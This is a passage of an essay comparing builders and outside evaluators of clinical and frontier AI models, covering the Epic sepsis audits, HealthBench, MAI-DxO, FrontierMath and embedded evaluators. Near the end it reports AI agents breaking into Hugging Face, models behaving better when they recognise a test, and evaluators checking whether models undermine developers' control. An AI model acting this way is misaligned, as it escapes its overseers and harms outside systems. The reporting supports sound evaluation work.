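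Any model has less data early in a stay, so part of the fall would have happened anyway. To see how much, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. On these figures, the shortage of early data may account for more than half of the fall in the Epic model's AUC, and the model's reliance on doctors' behaviour for much of the rest.

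The choice of hospital mattered too. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. Michigan's hospital is a large referral hospital, so it was probably a hard place for the model to do well.

Like the scaphoid fellow's rule about plaster casts, Epic's definition shaped both the model and the test. Epic had far more data than the Michigan team, but more data of the same kind would not have helped.

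### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the findings, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed, and that customers had "complete transparency" into it.

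The choice of threshold can't explain the main result, because an AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. The audit's threshold was also within Epic's recommended range, and a higher threshold would have missed more cases. The objection about tuning is fairer, since a locally adjusted model might have done better.

The figure of 183 comes from the audit and counts patients who had sepsis, did not receive antibiotics in time, and would have triggered an alert. But the model flagged roughly 6,900 stays, or about 38 for each of these patients. Each hospital has to decide whether one earlier diagnosis is worth 38 checks.

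Epic also pointed to a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina, in which use of its system was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis. Mortality is a more important measure than AUC, but this association can't establish that the model saved lives, because hospitals often improve sepsis care in other ways when they introduce an alert.

Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes a journal editorial on the audit. The editorial urged health systems to support data scientists who can test such models locally. It also warned that hospitals might be unable to validate more complex models, which would leave more of the responsibility with the developers.

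### The auditors were also builders

Several of the people who audited Epic's model also build clinical models. *Early identification of patients admitted to hospital for covid-19* (Kamran, Tang and colleagues, 2022) presents M-CURES, which predicts whether a patient with covid-19 will deteriorate within five days of admission. Singh, Erkin Ötles and John Donnelly, who had worked together on the 2021 audit, helped to develop it. Fahad Kamran, Thomas Valley and Jenna Wiens, who co-wrote the 2024 evaluation, did too.

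This is probably the best real example of builders checking a system other than their own. Singh is close to being a clinician-developer, and he had no part in Epic's model. However, a hospital statistician could also have done the audit by comparing the scores with the records. Building skills mattered more in 2024, when the team had to make a second model to separate the effect of having less data from the effect of relying on doctors' orders.

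The auditors were also, in a small way, Epic's rivals. The M-CURES team used another Epic product, the Deterioration Index, as the benchmark for their own model. This rivalry could have given them a reason to want Epic's models to look bad, but researchers at other hospitals also reported poor results for the sepsis model, and two of the original auditors later helped to produce much better results for its successor. Singh publicly praised Epic for letting other developers run their models inside its records system, but he also argued that a company needs more scrutiny when it both controls that marketplace and sells its own models in it.

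Singh has since moved from auditing one model to overseeing many. UC San Diego announced in *Karandeep Singh, MD, Named Inaugural Chief Health AI Officer* his appointment to the new post at its health system, starting at the end of 2023.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It uses a different algorithm and defines sepsis by clinical criteria instead of billing codes, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, all of which had retrained it. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at a hospital in Cleveland. Epic's own figures were 0.83 to 0.86, so the outsiders' results mostly matched or exceeded the developer's. The old version's AUC at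 the same sites ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

Most alerts were still false. At the threshold that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Wong and colleagues also warn that the AUC may be too high because doctors could see the alerts. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, which were both part of the study's definition of sepsis, so a false alarm could become a recorded case. Sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, which suggests this did not happen often.

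The evaluation also followed an exclusion rule from Epic. In its own validation, the company had found that scores in the first hour varied too much if the patient had not yet had a blood count, so it recommended disregarding those scores. The evaluators therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, who made up 10% of sepsis cases at one health system and 30% at Michigan. Epic deserves credit for finding the weakness, but doctors get no reliable warning about those patients, and the AUC does not reflect this. Unlike the plaster cast rule, the exclusion is on record, so a hospital can take it into account.

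Two groups in the Boston area tested the new version before clinicians saw its scores. For *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Dutta, McMurry and colleagues retrained the model on about 250,000 encounters at Mass General Brigham, then ran it silently on 198,494 others. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. With the definition that gave 0.89, the AUC fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order.

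Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the version without retraining on 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine. Evaluators usually take the highest score from each stay and check whether that patient developed sepsis. The AUC was 0.86 by this method, with about six false alerts for every true one. Tuttle and colleagues then evaluated each stay hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, which is closer to what a doctor who receives an alert needs to know. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. When they also simulated silencing alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do to spare their staff, the AUC fell to 0.53.

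These evaluators could expose the differences without Epic's code, as long as they had scores, records and a different idea of what to measure. A hospital relying on a single independent evaluation would have had only one of these answers, and perhaps not the one its doctors most needed.

The old version also remained in use after its faults were found. In August 2025, four years after the audit, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations still had it and 95 had moved to the new one.

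### Alerts that fail silently

Hospitals also write simpler alerts that follow fixed rules, such as warnings about dangerous drug combinations or reminders about overdue tests. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, an article on the law of clinical decision support systems (CDSS), quotes a 2016 analysis by Wright and others, who concluded that malfunctions were widespread and that existing testing, monitoring and feedback were "inadequate to detect CDSS malfunctions before they reach users". If they are right, builders often miss these faults, and clinicians who had no part in building the alerts are the first to encounter them.

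*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases from a range of healthcare organisations. Some alerts appeared when they shouldn't have, and others failed to appear. A common cause was an error in the lists of medication routes that the alerts used. The lists included routes by which a drug barely reaches the rest of the body, such as applying an ointment to the skin.

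Suppose an alert reminds doctors to prescribe an antibiotic for patients with a serious infection, unless they are already receiving one. If the alert's list of antibiotics includes ointments, a patient using antibiotic cream on a graze counts as treated, and the reminder never appears. The opposite error, an alert that appears when it shouldn't, is easier to spot. If a warning about a drug's effect on the kidneys keeps appearing for patients who use the drug only as eyedrops, somebody will soon complain.

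Clinicians are therefore well placed to report unnecessary alerts but can hardly report one they never saw. To find a missing alert, somebody has to count how often each alert appears and investigate any drop, or check whether it appeared for patients who should have triggered it. The people who maintain the alerts are best able to do this, because they know the rules and have access to the logs. They also need to know that an ointment doesn't treat a serious infection, so a clinician-developer's mixture of knowledge is useful here.

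That knowledge would not guarantee success. Several organisations had made similar mistakes with medication routes, just as the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment made similar mistakes in the difficult parts of their program. Collecting the cases showed their common cause. A hospital that looked only at its own alert might have thought the error was an isolated slip.

### Watson for Oncology

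IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments. Clinicians at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained it, so its builders included some of the field's leading specialists. Hospitals elsewhere tested it mainly by comparing its recommendations with their own doctors' decisions.

*Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual method of testing Watson. Watson sorted the possible treatments into "Recommended", "For consideration" and "Not recommended", and the researchers compared these with the choice of a multidisciplinary team, a group of specialists who agree on each patient's care. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine such studies covering 2,463 patients. It counted Watson and the team as agreeing if the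 team's choice was in "Recommended" or "For consideration".

Watson's agreement with doctors varied by country and by cancer. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* lists results from several hospitals. In India, Watson agreed with the doctors in 96.4% of lung cancer cases but 81% of colon cancer cases. In one set of past cases from Thailand, agreement was 94% for rectal cancer and only 56% for cervical cancer. In a Chinese study, it was 96.9% for lung cancer and 79% for breast cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reports 91% agreement across 250 cases at a Shanghai hospital, but only 72% for stage II rectal cancers.

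These percentages don't show how often Watson was right. A case would count as a success if Watson and the doctors recommended the same poor treatment, and as a failure if Watson recommended a better treatment than the doctors did. Counting "For consideration" treatments also makes agreement easier, because Watson can list several and only one has to match. If the doctors saw Watson's recommendations before they decided, some of the agreement may be automation bias.

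Disagreements with Watson in the Thai study often reflected regional guidelines, while the main reason in the Chinese study was cost. Specialists in New York could not be expected to know what patients in China could afford, however well they understood cancer. Local doctors could see the problem as soon as they read the recommendation, without any technical knowledge of Watson.

Some of the people who made these comparisons were insiders. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) studied patients at a Bangkok hospital, and its authors included employees of IBM Watson Health. *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) examined 65 patients with advanced stomach cancer at a Korean hospital. Many of its authors had also worked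 on the Korean study of colorectal cancer, so the two are not independent confirmations. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) also looked at patients' prognosis, which is closer to what a hospital needs to know. But patients whose doctors depart from standard advice may be older or sicker to begin with.

### A fault that the builders traced

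Builders sometimes find a fault that an outsider could detect but not explain. In 2020 a team at the University of Michigan began a silent test of its own model for predicting which patients will catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that spreads in hospitals and infects the bowel. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) reports that over a year and 26,864 hospital stays the model had an AUC of 0.767, compared with 0.778 on records from the previous year, a difference that could be due to chance. But the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and what happened, rose from 0.163 to 0.189, a change unlikely to be due to chance.

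The pandemic was an obvious possible cause, since it had changed both the patients and the hospital's routines. Another was the way data reached the model. The team had developed the model on a research database, where records arrive between a day and a week late, after several stages of processing. The live model could use only the data that had reached it within eight hours. For example, nurses may enter a measurement late and backdate it, so the database can contain a value that nobody could have used at the time.

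To separate the two causes, the team waited and then extracted the live year's records again from the research database. They now had two versions of the data for the same patients, and could divide the drop in performance into two parts:

total drop = (previous year, research data − live year, research data) + (live year, research data − live year, live data)

The left-hand bracket measures the effect of changes in patients and care, and the right-hand one measures the effect of the data supply. The data supply was the main cause of the drop, and Ötles and colleagues proposed ways to reduce the difference. An outsider with only the scores could have measured the drop but would probably have blamed the pandemic.

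This supports the builders' side, although the fault was easy to admit because the drop was small, no doctor had relied on the scores, and explaining the drop gave the team a paper to publish. Ötles also helped audit Epic's model, and so found faults as a builder and as an outsider in the same year.

### Faults that never reach the literature

The table compares these prediction and advice systems, together with the pneumonia models from the 1990s whose builders noticed the asthma rule.

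| Fault | Builder | Who found it | Access | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia models treat asthma as protective | Research team | The same team, with its doctors | Data, code and a readable model | Before use |
| Epic's first sepsis model predicts poorly before treatment | Epic | Researchers at a customer hospital | Scores and patient records | About three years after release |
| Epic's second model is unreliable in the first hour without a blood count | Epic | Epic | Its own model and test data | During its own validation |
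| The *C. difficile* model's live data differ from its research data | Michigan researchers | The same team | Model, records and both data supplies | During a silent test |
| Watson's advice doesn't suit local guidelines or budgets | IBM and Memorial Sloan Kettering | Doctors at hospitals in Asia | Watson's advice and their own decisions | When they compared the two |

Builders found faults before anyone relied on the system, and outsiders found others afterwards, partly because outsiders rarely see a model before its release. The faults outsiders find in use are therefore nearly always ones the builders missed or left in place, so a collection of them will make builders look careless no matter how many others they caught.

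Most faults that builders catch are never published. A fellow who notices that the wrist model has confused left and right hands will correct the labels, and no journal would publish an article about it. But an outsider who finds a fault in a model that hundreds of hospitals use has the material for an important paper.

Readers can't tell from the published record what share of faults the builders caught before release. Suppose that a group of models has 100 faults. The builders find 80 before release and publish two of them. Outsiders later find ten of the remaining 20 and publish eight. Readers would see ten faults, eight of them found by outsiders, and might conclude that builders find very little, even though the builders caught 80%. The literature would look the same if the models had started with 40 faults and the builders had caught only 20 of them, or 50%.

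Developers may also leave disappointing results unpublished, which can hide failures. Even favourable results can be hard to find. Wong and colleagues' source for Epic's figures on its second model was a video meeting with two of the company's employees. Outsiders choose what to audit, often because something already looks suspicious, so their findings don't show how common faults are either.

A hospital could learn more by logging every fault, including trivial ones, and recording who found it and at what stage. It could also ask the builder and an outsider to search the same model separately. Suppose the builder finds 20 faults, the outsider finds 15, and ten are on both lists. The builder has then found two-thirds of the faults the outsider found. If the builder has also found two-thirds of all the faults in the model, there are about 30 in total, and about five are still undiscovered.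 Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if the builder and the outsider tend to miss the same faults.

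## Domain experts who both train and test frontier models

A builder and an outsider are especially likely to miss the same faults if experts with the same beliefs trained the model and wrote its test. This is hard to avoid with frontier models, which answer open questions about medicine, law or mathematics. A hospital can check its wrist model against MRI scans, but the developer of a frontier model usually needs experts in each subject to decide which answers are good. The developer may then ask similar experts, or the same ones, to test the model.

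### What companies hire experts to do

A company first trains a frontier model on an enormous amount of text, then trains it further with experts' help. A physician might write an ideal reply to a patient's question, and the company adjusts the model to make similar replies more likely. Or the physician might compare two of the model's replies and choose the better one. With thousands of such choices, the company can train a second model to predict which replies physicians prefer, and use its predictions to reward the first.

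Experts also write rubrics, which list what a good answer should include or avoid. A company can use a rubric to test a model by counting how many of the criteria an answer meets, and to train it by rewarding answers that meet more of them. Before release, experts may also probe the model, for instance by asking for a dangerous dose of a drug in several ways. The company can then train the model on the failures they find. Embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators with access close to an employee's, may also do some of this probing.

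A physician who has never written code can influence a model a great deal by writing answers used to train it. One who wrote the training answers about wrist injuries is as much a builder as a radiologist who labels X-rays for a hospital's model. That physician shouldn't judge how well the model they helped train handles wrist injuries.

Institutions can also both build and test models. Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* mentions hundreds of clinicians and external reviewers, and describes a frontier health care model that Microsoft is creating with the Mayo Clinic. CHAI once planned for Mayo to host one of its assurance laboratories, which would have given Mayo a conflict of interest in testing that model.

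### How HealthBench turns opinions into scores

OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of how well language models handle conversations about health, in May 2025. The company built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). It contains 5,000 realistic conversations, each with its own rubric. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar Chinese test, counts 48,562 criteria in HealthBench's rubrics, with a median of 11 per conversation.

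The physicians give each criterion a number of points, which is negative if an answer should avoid the thing described. Another language model then reads the answer and decides which criteria it meets. The score for one conversation is:

score = points earned ÷ highest possible number of points

Suppose a patient fell on an outstretched hand yesterday. The X-ray was normal, but the base of the thumb still hurts, and the patient asks a chatbot what to do. The table shows an invented rubric and how one answer scores on it.

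| Criterion | Points available | Does the answer meet it? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that an early X-ray can miss a scaphoid fracture | 7 | Yes | 7 |
| Advises a splint and further imaging | 8 | No | 0 |
| Asks about numbness in the fingers | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Uses plain language | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Tells the patient that the normal X-ray rules out a fracture | −8 | No | 0 |

The answer earns 12 of 20 points, or 60%, even though it leaves out the most important advice. *ClinConsensus* calls this compensatory scoring because points for one criterion make up for failing another. It uses a stricter rule for its own test.

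The score also depends on the weights. If the physicians had made the splint and imaging worth 18 points, the same answer would have scored 40%. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes a competing test, objects that people set HealthBench's weights by hand without explaining why one item counts for more than another. It adds that nothing formally links the rubrics to the strength of the medical evidence.

An average can hide bad answers, just as a single score can. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that frontier models doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year. But their worst-case performance was a third lower than their average, and they were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information. OpenAI made the test that revealed these weaknesses, so a developer's own test can expose its models' faults.

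OpenAI also compared its models with physicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that in September 2024, physicians could improve older models' answers by editing them, while physicians who wrote answers without AI scored lowest. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the physicians. OpenAI acknowledged that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies to medical questions. A doctor might cover the urgent point in two sentences, while a model that writes a full page has more chances to meet the other scoring criteria.

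The company's later test, *HealthBench Professional*, covers tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT at work, such as writing documents or getting a second opinion on a patient. It has 525 cases and adjusts scores for answer length, which can influence automated graders, as *InclusionMed* (2026) explains.

Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* quotes Justin Norden, chief executive of Qualified Health, who praised HealthBench as an open test. He said that the need to show evidence had been a huge barrier to using AI in medicine.

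### How the test can feed back into training

It is unclear what OpenAI paid the physicians, or whether any of them also wrote or graded its training examples. Even if none did, testing can still influence training. HealthBench lists every criterion that an answer missed, so engineers can see what to fix, as TechRound points out. If a model repeatedly fails to ask about allergies, they can retrain it to ask.

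This is good for patients, but it makes the next score harder to interpret. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4o scored 32.0% on HealthBench and a version of GPT-5 scored 67.2%. Some of that gain probably reflects better medical answers. If the engineers used the rubrics as a guide, some may also reflect better knowledge of what HealthBench rewards. An outsider with only the two scores can't tell how much.

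For *HealthBench Professional*, OpenAI deliberately chose cases that were difficult for its own latest models. This probably makes its models look worse than their rivals. Suppose OpenAI's model and a competitor's each fail 30% of the candidate cases, but mostly different ones. If OpenAI keeps only the cases its own model failed, its model will score badly and the competitor's will score quite well.

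The choice also makes OpenAI less likely to keep cases where the model and the physicians make the same mistake. A case looks difficult only when the model's answer scores badly against the physicians' rubric, and an answer that shares their mistake scores well.

### When trainers and test writers share a mistake

For example, the physicians who write a model's training answers might believe that a wrist isn't broken if it still looks normal on an X-ray two weeks after an injury. In fact, some scaphoid fractures are still invisible then, and a patient who is still in pain may need an MRI scan. If the physicians who write the test learned the same rule at medical school, they would score the model's wrong answer as correct.

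The test has 100 conversations, and in 20 of them the right answer depends on this rule. One model has learned the rule from its trainers, while another recommends a scan instead. Each model answers 72 of the other 80 correctly.

| Model | Advice in the 20 cases | Score on the test | Answers that are really right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the mistaken rule | No fracture, no scan | 92% | 72% |
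| Not trained on the rule | MRI scan | 72% | 92% |

The test ranks the models in the wrong order, and the better one loses 20 points for disagreeing with the physicians. A company that used the test to decide which version to release would choose the worse model. If it used the rubrics for further training, it would teach the better model the physicians' mistake.

Asking several physicians to agree on each rubric reduces individual slips but can make a shared mistake more likely to remain. If three physicians each had an independent 20% chance of making a given error, a majority would make it only about 10% of the time. But if 80% of physicians believe the two-week rule, a majority of three chosen at random will believe it about 90% of the time, so the panel is more likely to be wrong than a single physician.

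At least three physicians write and adjudicate the rubrics in *HealthBench Professional*, and one version of the original HealthBench uses criteria that at least two physicians validated. The GPT-5 version scored 95.7% on those validated criteria, which is good evidence that the model does what physicians agree it should do. Physicians are usually right when they agree, but the score provides no evidence about the cases where they are wrong.

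Paying the experts differently would not solve this. Higher fees might attract more experienced physicians, and paying by the hour instead of by the item might stop them rushing, but a careful physician who believes the two-week rule will still write it into the rubric. A bonus for agreeing with colleagues would discourage the few who have doubts. A bonus for catching the model's errors would encourage scepticism, but nobody would claim it for advice they thought was correct. Having an independent charity pay for the whole test could reduce conflicts of interest, but those aren't the source of the shared mistake, so the physicians would still believe the rule.

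The company could learn more by checking the advice against something other than physicians' opinions. In the wrist example, it could use records of patients who had an MRI scan after two normal X-rays. *GAPS* instead generates its rubrics automatically from medical guidelines. This would catch a rule the guidelines had dropped, but not one they still contained.

Choosing physicians with different training also helps, so OpenAI was sensible to recruit from 60 countries. Still, *ClinConsensus* notes that HealthBench is written in English and does not cover guidelines specific to China. Hospitals in Asia had a similar problem with Watson for Oncology, whose New York trainers did not know what Chinese patients could afford.

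### Microsoft's test of its own diagnostic system

Microsoft researchers built both the diagnostic system MAI-DxO and the test for it, SD Bench. They had a firmer standard for judging the system because a medical journal had already published the final diagnosis for each of the hardest cases. In October 2026 they reported in *Science* that the system was far more accurate than general physicians, and Microsoft AI announced the study as *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

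MAI-DxO coordinates a simulated panel of clinicians. It decides what to ask about the patient's history, which examinations and tests to order, and when it has enough information to make a diagnosis (KSL, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026). The test works the same way for people and machines, with a program called the Gatekeeper holding the case record and releasing information only on request.

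An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), shows how much the team had to decide in building such an evaluation. When a doctor or the AI orders a test that the real patient never had, the Gatekeeper makes up a result without disclosing that it is invented. This is probably better than refusing, which would hint that the test was irrelevant. But a language model may find another model's invented results easier to interpret than a doctor does, and an outside team might have wanted to check for that.

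The largest difference between the published comparisons came from how the researchers treated the physicians. The figures in the table come from a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*.

| Cases | Physicians' resources | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | No reference materials | 83% | 22% | 61 points |
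| The same cases | Textbooks and the internet | 83% | 36% | 47 points |
| More typical emergency cases | | 80% | 47% | 33 points |

The 2025 version gave only one figure for physicians, 20%, against 80% for MAI-DxO, or 85.5% when the team set it up for maximum accuracy. The *Science* study made the comparison fairer by adding physicians who could look things up, which narrowed the gap by 14 points. According to 박, TechCrunch also objected that the physicians were internists and generalists, whereas a real hospital would refer such difficult cases to specialists or a team. Specialists might have closed more of the gap, but nobody has measured how much.

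Because the journal's cases are public, a language model may also have read some of the answers during training. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* reports that in June 2025 the team ran MAI-DxO on a case the journal had published that day. The model could hardly have memorised it, but one case isn't enough to show how accurate the system is on new ones.

Microsoft plans to share the test's code and its method of estimating costs with researchers. Outsiders will then be able to examine the Gatekeeper, but they would also need MAI-DxO to repeat the main result. Microsoft's researchers and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston are also preparing to test the system on emergency patients, which will be more realistic but still not independent of Microsoft.

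Another study has already tested OpenAI's older model o1 on records of real emergency patients from the same hospital. When patients first arrived, o1 gave an exact or close diagnosis 67% of the time, more than 10% better than two physicians, according to R&D World. Later in the patients' care, its lead was 2% to 10%. The researchers stressed that o1 worked from text alone, while doctors also rely on images, sounds and how a patient behaves. In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), David Reich of Mount Sinai, who was not involved in the study, called the model quite accurate and said the open question was how to use it to improve care.

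This supports Microsoft's claim that AI can diagnose better than general physicians, but the lead was much smaller. The developer effect might explain some of the difference, and so might the choice of cases, since o1 was tested on ordinary emergencies and MAI-DxO's largest lead was on puzzling cases that generalists seldom see.

### The dispute over FrontierMath

Experts who write a test without helping to train any model can also find that a developer has the answers. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress, asked mathematicians to write FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished problems. OpenAI then announced that o3 had solved about 25% of them. Meyer (2025) reports in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that critics called the company manipulative when they learned that it had funded the test.

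According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had the solutions to all but 50. Epoch would withhold the solutions to those 50 to allow an independent check. In *bruce's Shortform*, bruce pointed out that this set did not yet exist when the dispute broke out in January 2025.

Many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. Replying to the original complaint, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, an Epoch staff member said that Epoch's contract had barred it from revealing its funder and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch later stated that it could have told contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

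OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and no proof emerged during the dispute that it had trained on them. But a developer can benefit from the answers in other ways. Its engineers could score several versions of a model and announce the best one, or notice that the model fails at geometry and train it on other geometry problems.

Comparing a model's score on the 50 withheld problems with its score on the other 250 could reveal only a large advantage. If the model's true success rate were 25%, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points between the two scores.

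Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to data before they took part. The FrontierMath page now carries a notice about OpenAI's funding and exclusive access, and Epoch AI's *Support Us* lists its donors, including one that gave $70,000 in March 2025 to improve the benchmark. These changes dealt with disclosure and access, and did not show whether the mathematicians had got the problems right.

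In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 338 problems in the set. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, an AI-assisted review had found the errors. They were made by specialists working on very hard problems, and stricter funding rules would not have prevented them.

Epoch's newer tests don't need an answer key because a computer can check the solutions. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of problems that mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to solve. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 more that were open as of August 2026, written in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify a proof. No developer can obtain the answers in advance, because nobody has them. People still have to translate each problem into Lean, and a mistake could make a computer accept a proof of the wrong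 statement, but other mathematicians can read the translation and correct it.

### A laboratory trial with biology novices

Researchers can sometimes measure what happens when people act on a model's advice, even in medicine, which has no equivalent of Lean. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* to find out whether AI helps beginners learn laboratory skills that someone could misuse. Companies had been judging this risk largely from written tests, on which models had begun to beat experts. OpenAI's o3, for example, outperformed 94% of virologists on laboratory problems in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models.

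The trial randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One could use the internet, and the other could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, the participants worked on tasks such as keeping human cells alive and assembling pieces of DNA. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet-only group succeeded, a difference that was close to statistical significance.

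The models' written knowledge was a poor predictor of these results. In a companion survey, biologists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to complete the core tasks. The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences or materials, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a bad answer. An expert who wrote or graded such a test would have that knowledge.

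The trial's standard of success also didn't depend on whether experts liked the advice. Machines counted living cells and read DNA sequences, so a mistaken belief among the models' trainers could not raise the score. Researchers set the thresholds, and they lowered the one for producing a harmless virus after the study ended. But they did so before learning who had used AI, so they could not have chosen it to favour either group.

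Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the trial, but the AI industry was still involved. One of the trial's two senior authors works at METR. Two foundations, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, funded it along with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. Staff from six AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also helped design or run the study. A ten-person advisory board, including two representatives of funders, had to authorise publication.

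The trial was less independent than a 2026 study of language models' clinical reasoning by researchers at Mass General Brigham, whose funder had no part in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish. But the companies' help was probably useful, because the participants used models without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests, and outsiders would have struggled to arrange that alone. To protect the results, an independent statistician assigned the groups, the researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the people judging the samples did not know which group had produced them. A funder who wanted a particular result would have had few chances to influence it after the trial began.

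The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took a team of four more than a year. METR notes that some leading written biology tests have comparable costs, with one estimated at $2.9 million, and that finding capable staff is a bigger obstacle than money. Low success rates also made the trial less informative than planned. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

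In return, it gave later researchers a measured success rate for novices, which experts had disagreed about. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters' predictions about biological threats moved closer together after they learned of the result and saw one another's estimates.

The trial's biggest drawback may have been how long it took. AI companies launched four new frontier models while it was under way, and its results cover models from mid-2025. METR therefore suggests running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker written tests can be trusted, instead of delaying every release for one. This would work only if a company could still tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result, which it cannot do once people have downloaded the model.

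## How independent the outside evaluators of frontier models are

The biology trial could use models without their safety filters only because the companies agreed to supply them. Most outside work on frontier models also needs the developer's permission. A hospital that doubts a vendor's figures can test the product on its own patients, but outsiders can examine how OpenAI trains a model only if the company allows it. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began to give outside evaluators access, on terms that leave the companies with much of the control.

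### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers used to receive a model shortly before its release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, that METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs, and government institutes in the US and UK had tested early and near-final versions of its o3 model.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests just before release come too late. A model can do harm inside the company long before then, and it may behave better when it recognises a test. Safety also depends on things that no test of the model can measure, such as whether the company monitors the model everywhere its staff use it. Apollo gives the example of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models,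 in July 2026. The problem arose long before the stage of development at which outsiders would normally have tested the model.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. The company announced the first such team, from METR, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions.

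Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests of frontier models go wrong, hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. METR fits this description better than Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic also uses as an evaluator. In December 2025 Anthropic and Accenture announced a partnership to sell services built on Claude, Anthropic's model.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four organisations. Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine their developers' control, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for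 succeeding at tasks. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar faults. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, will help to monitor and debug training.

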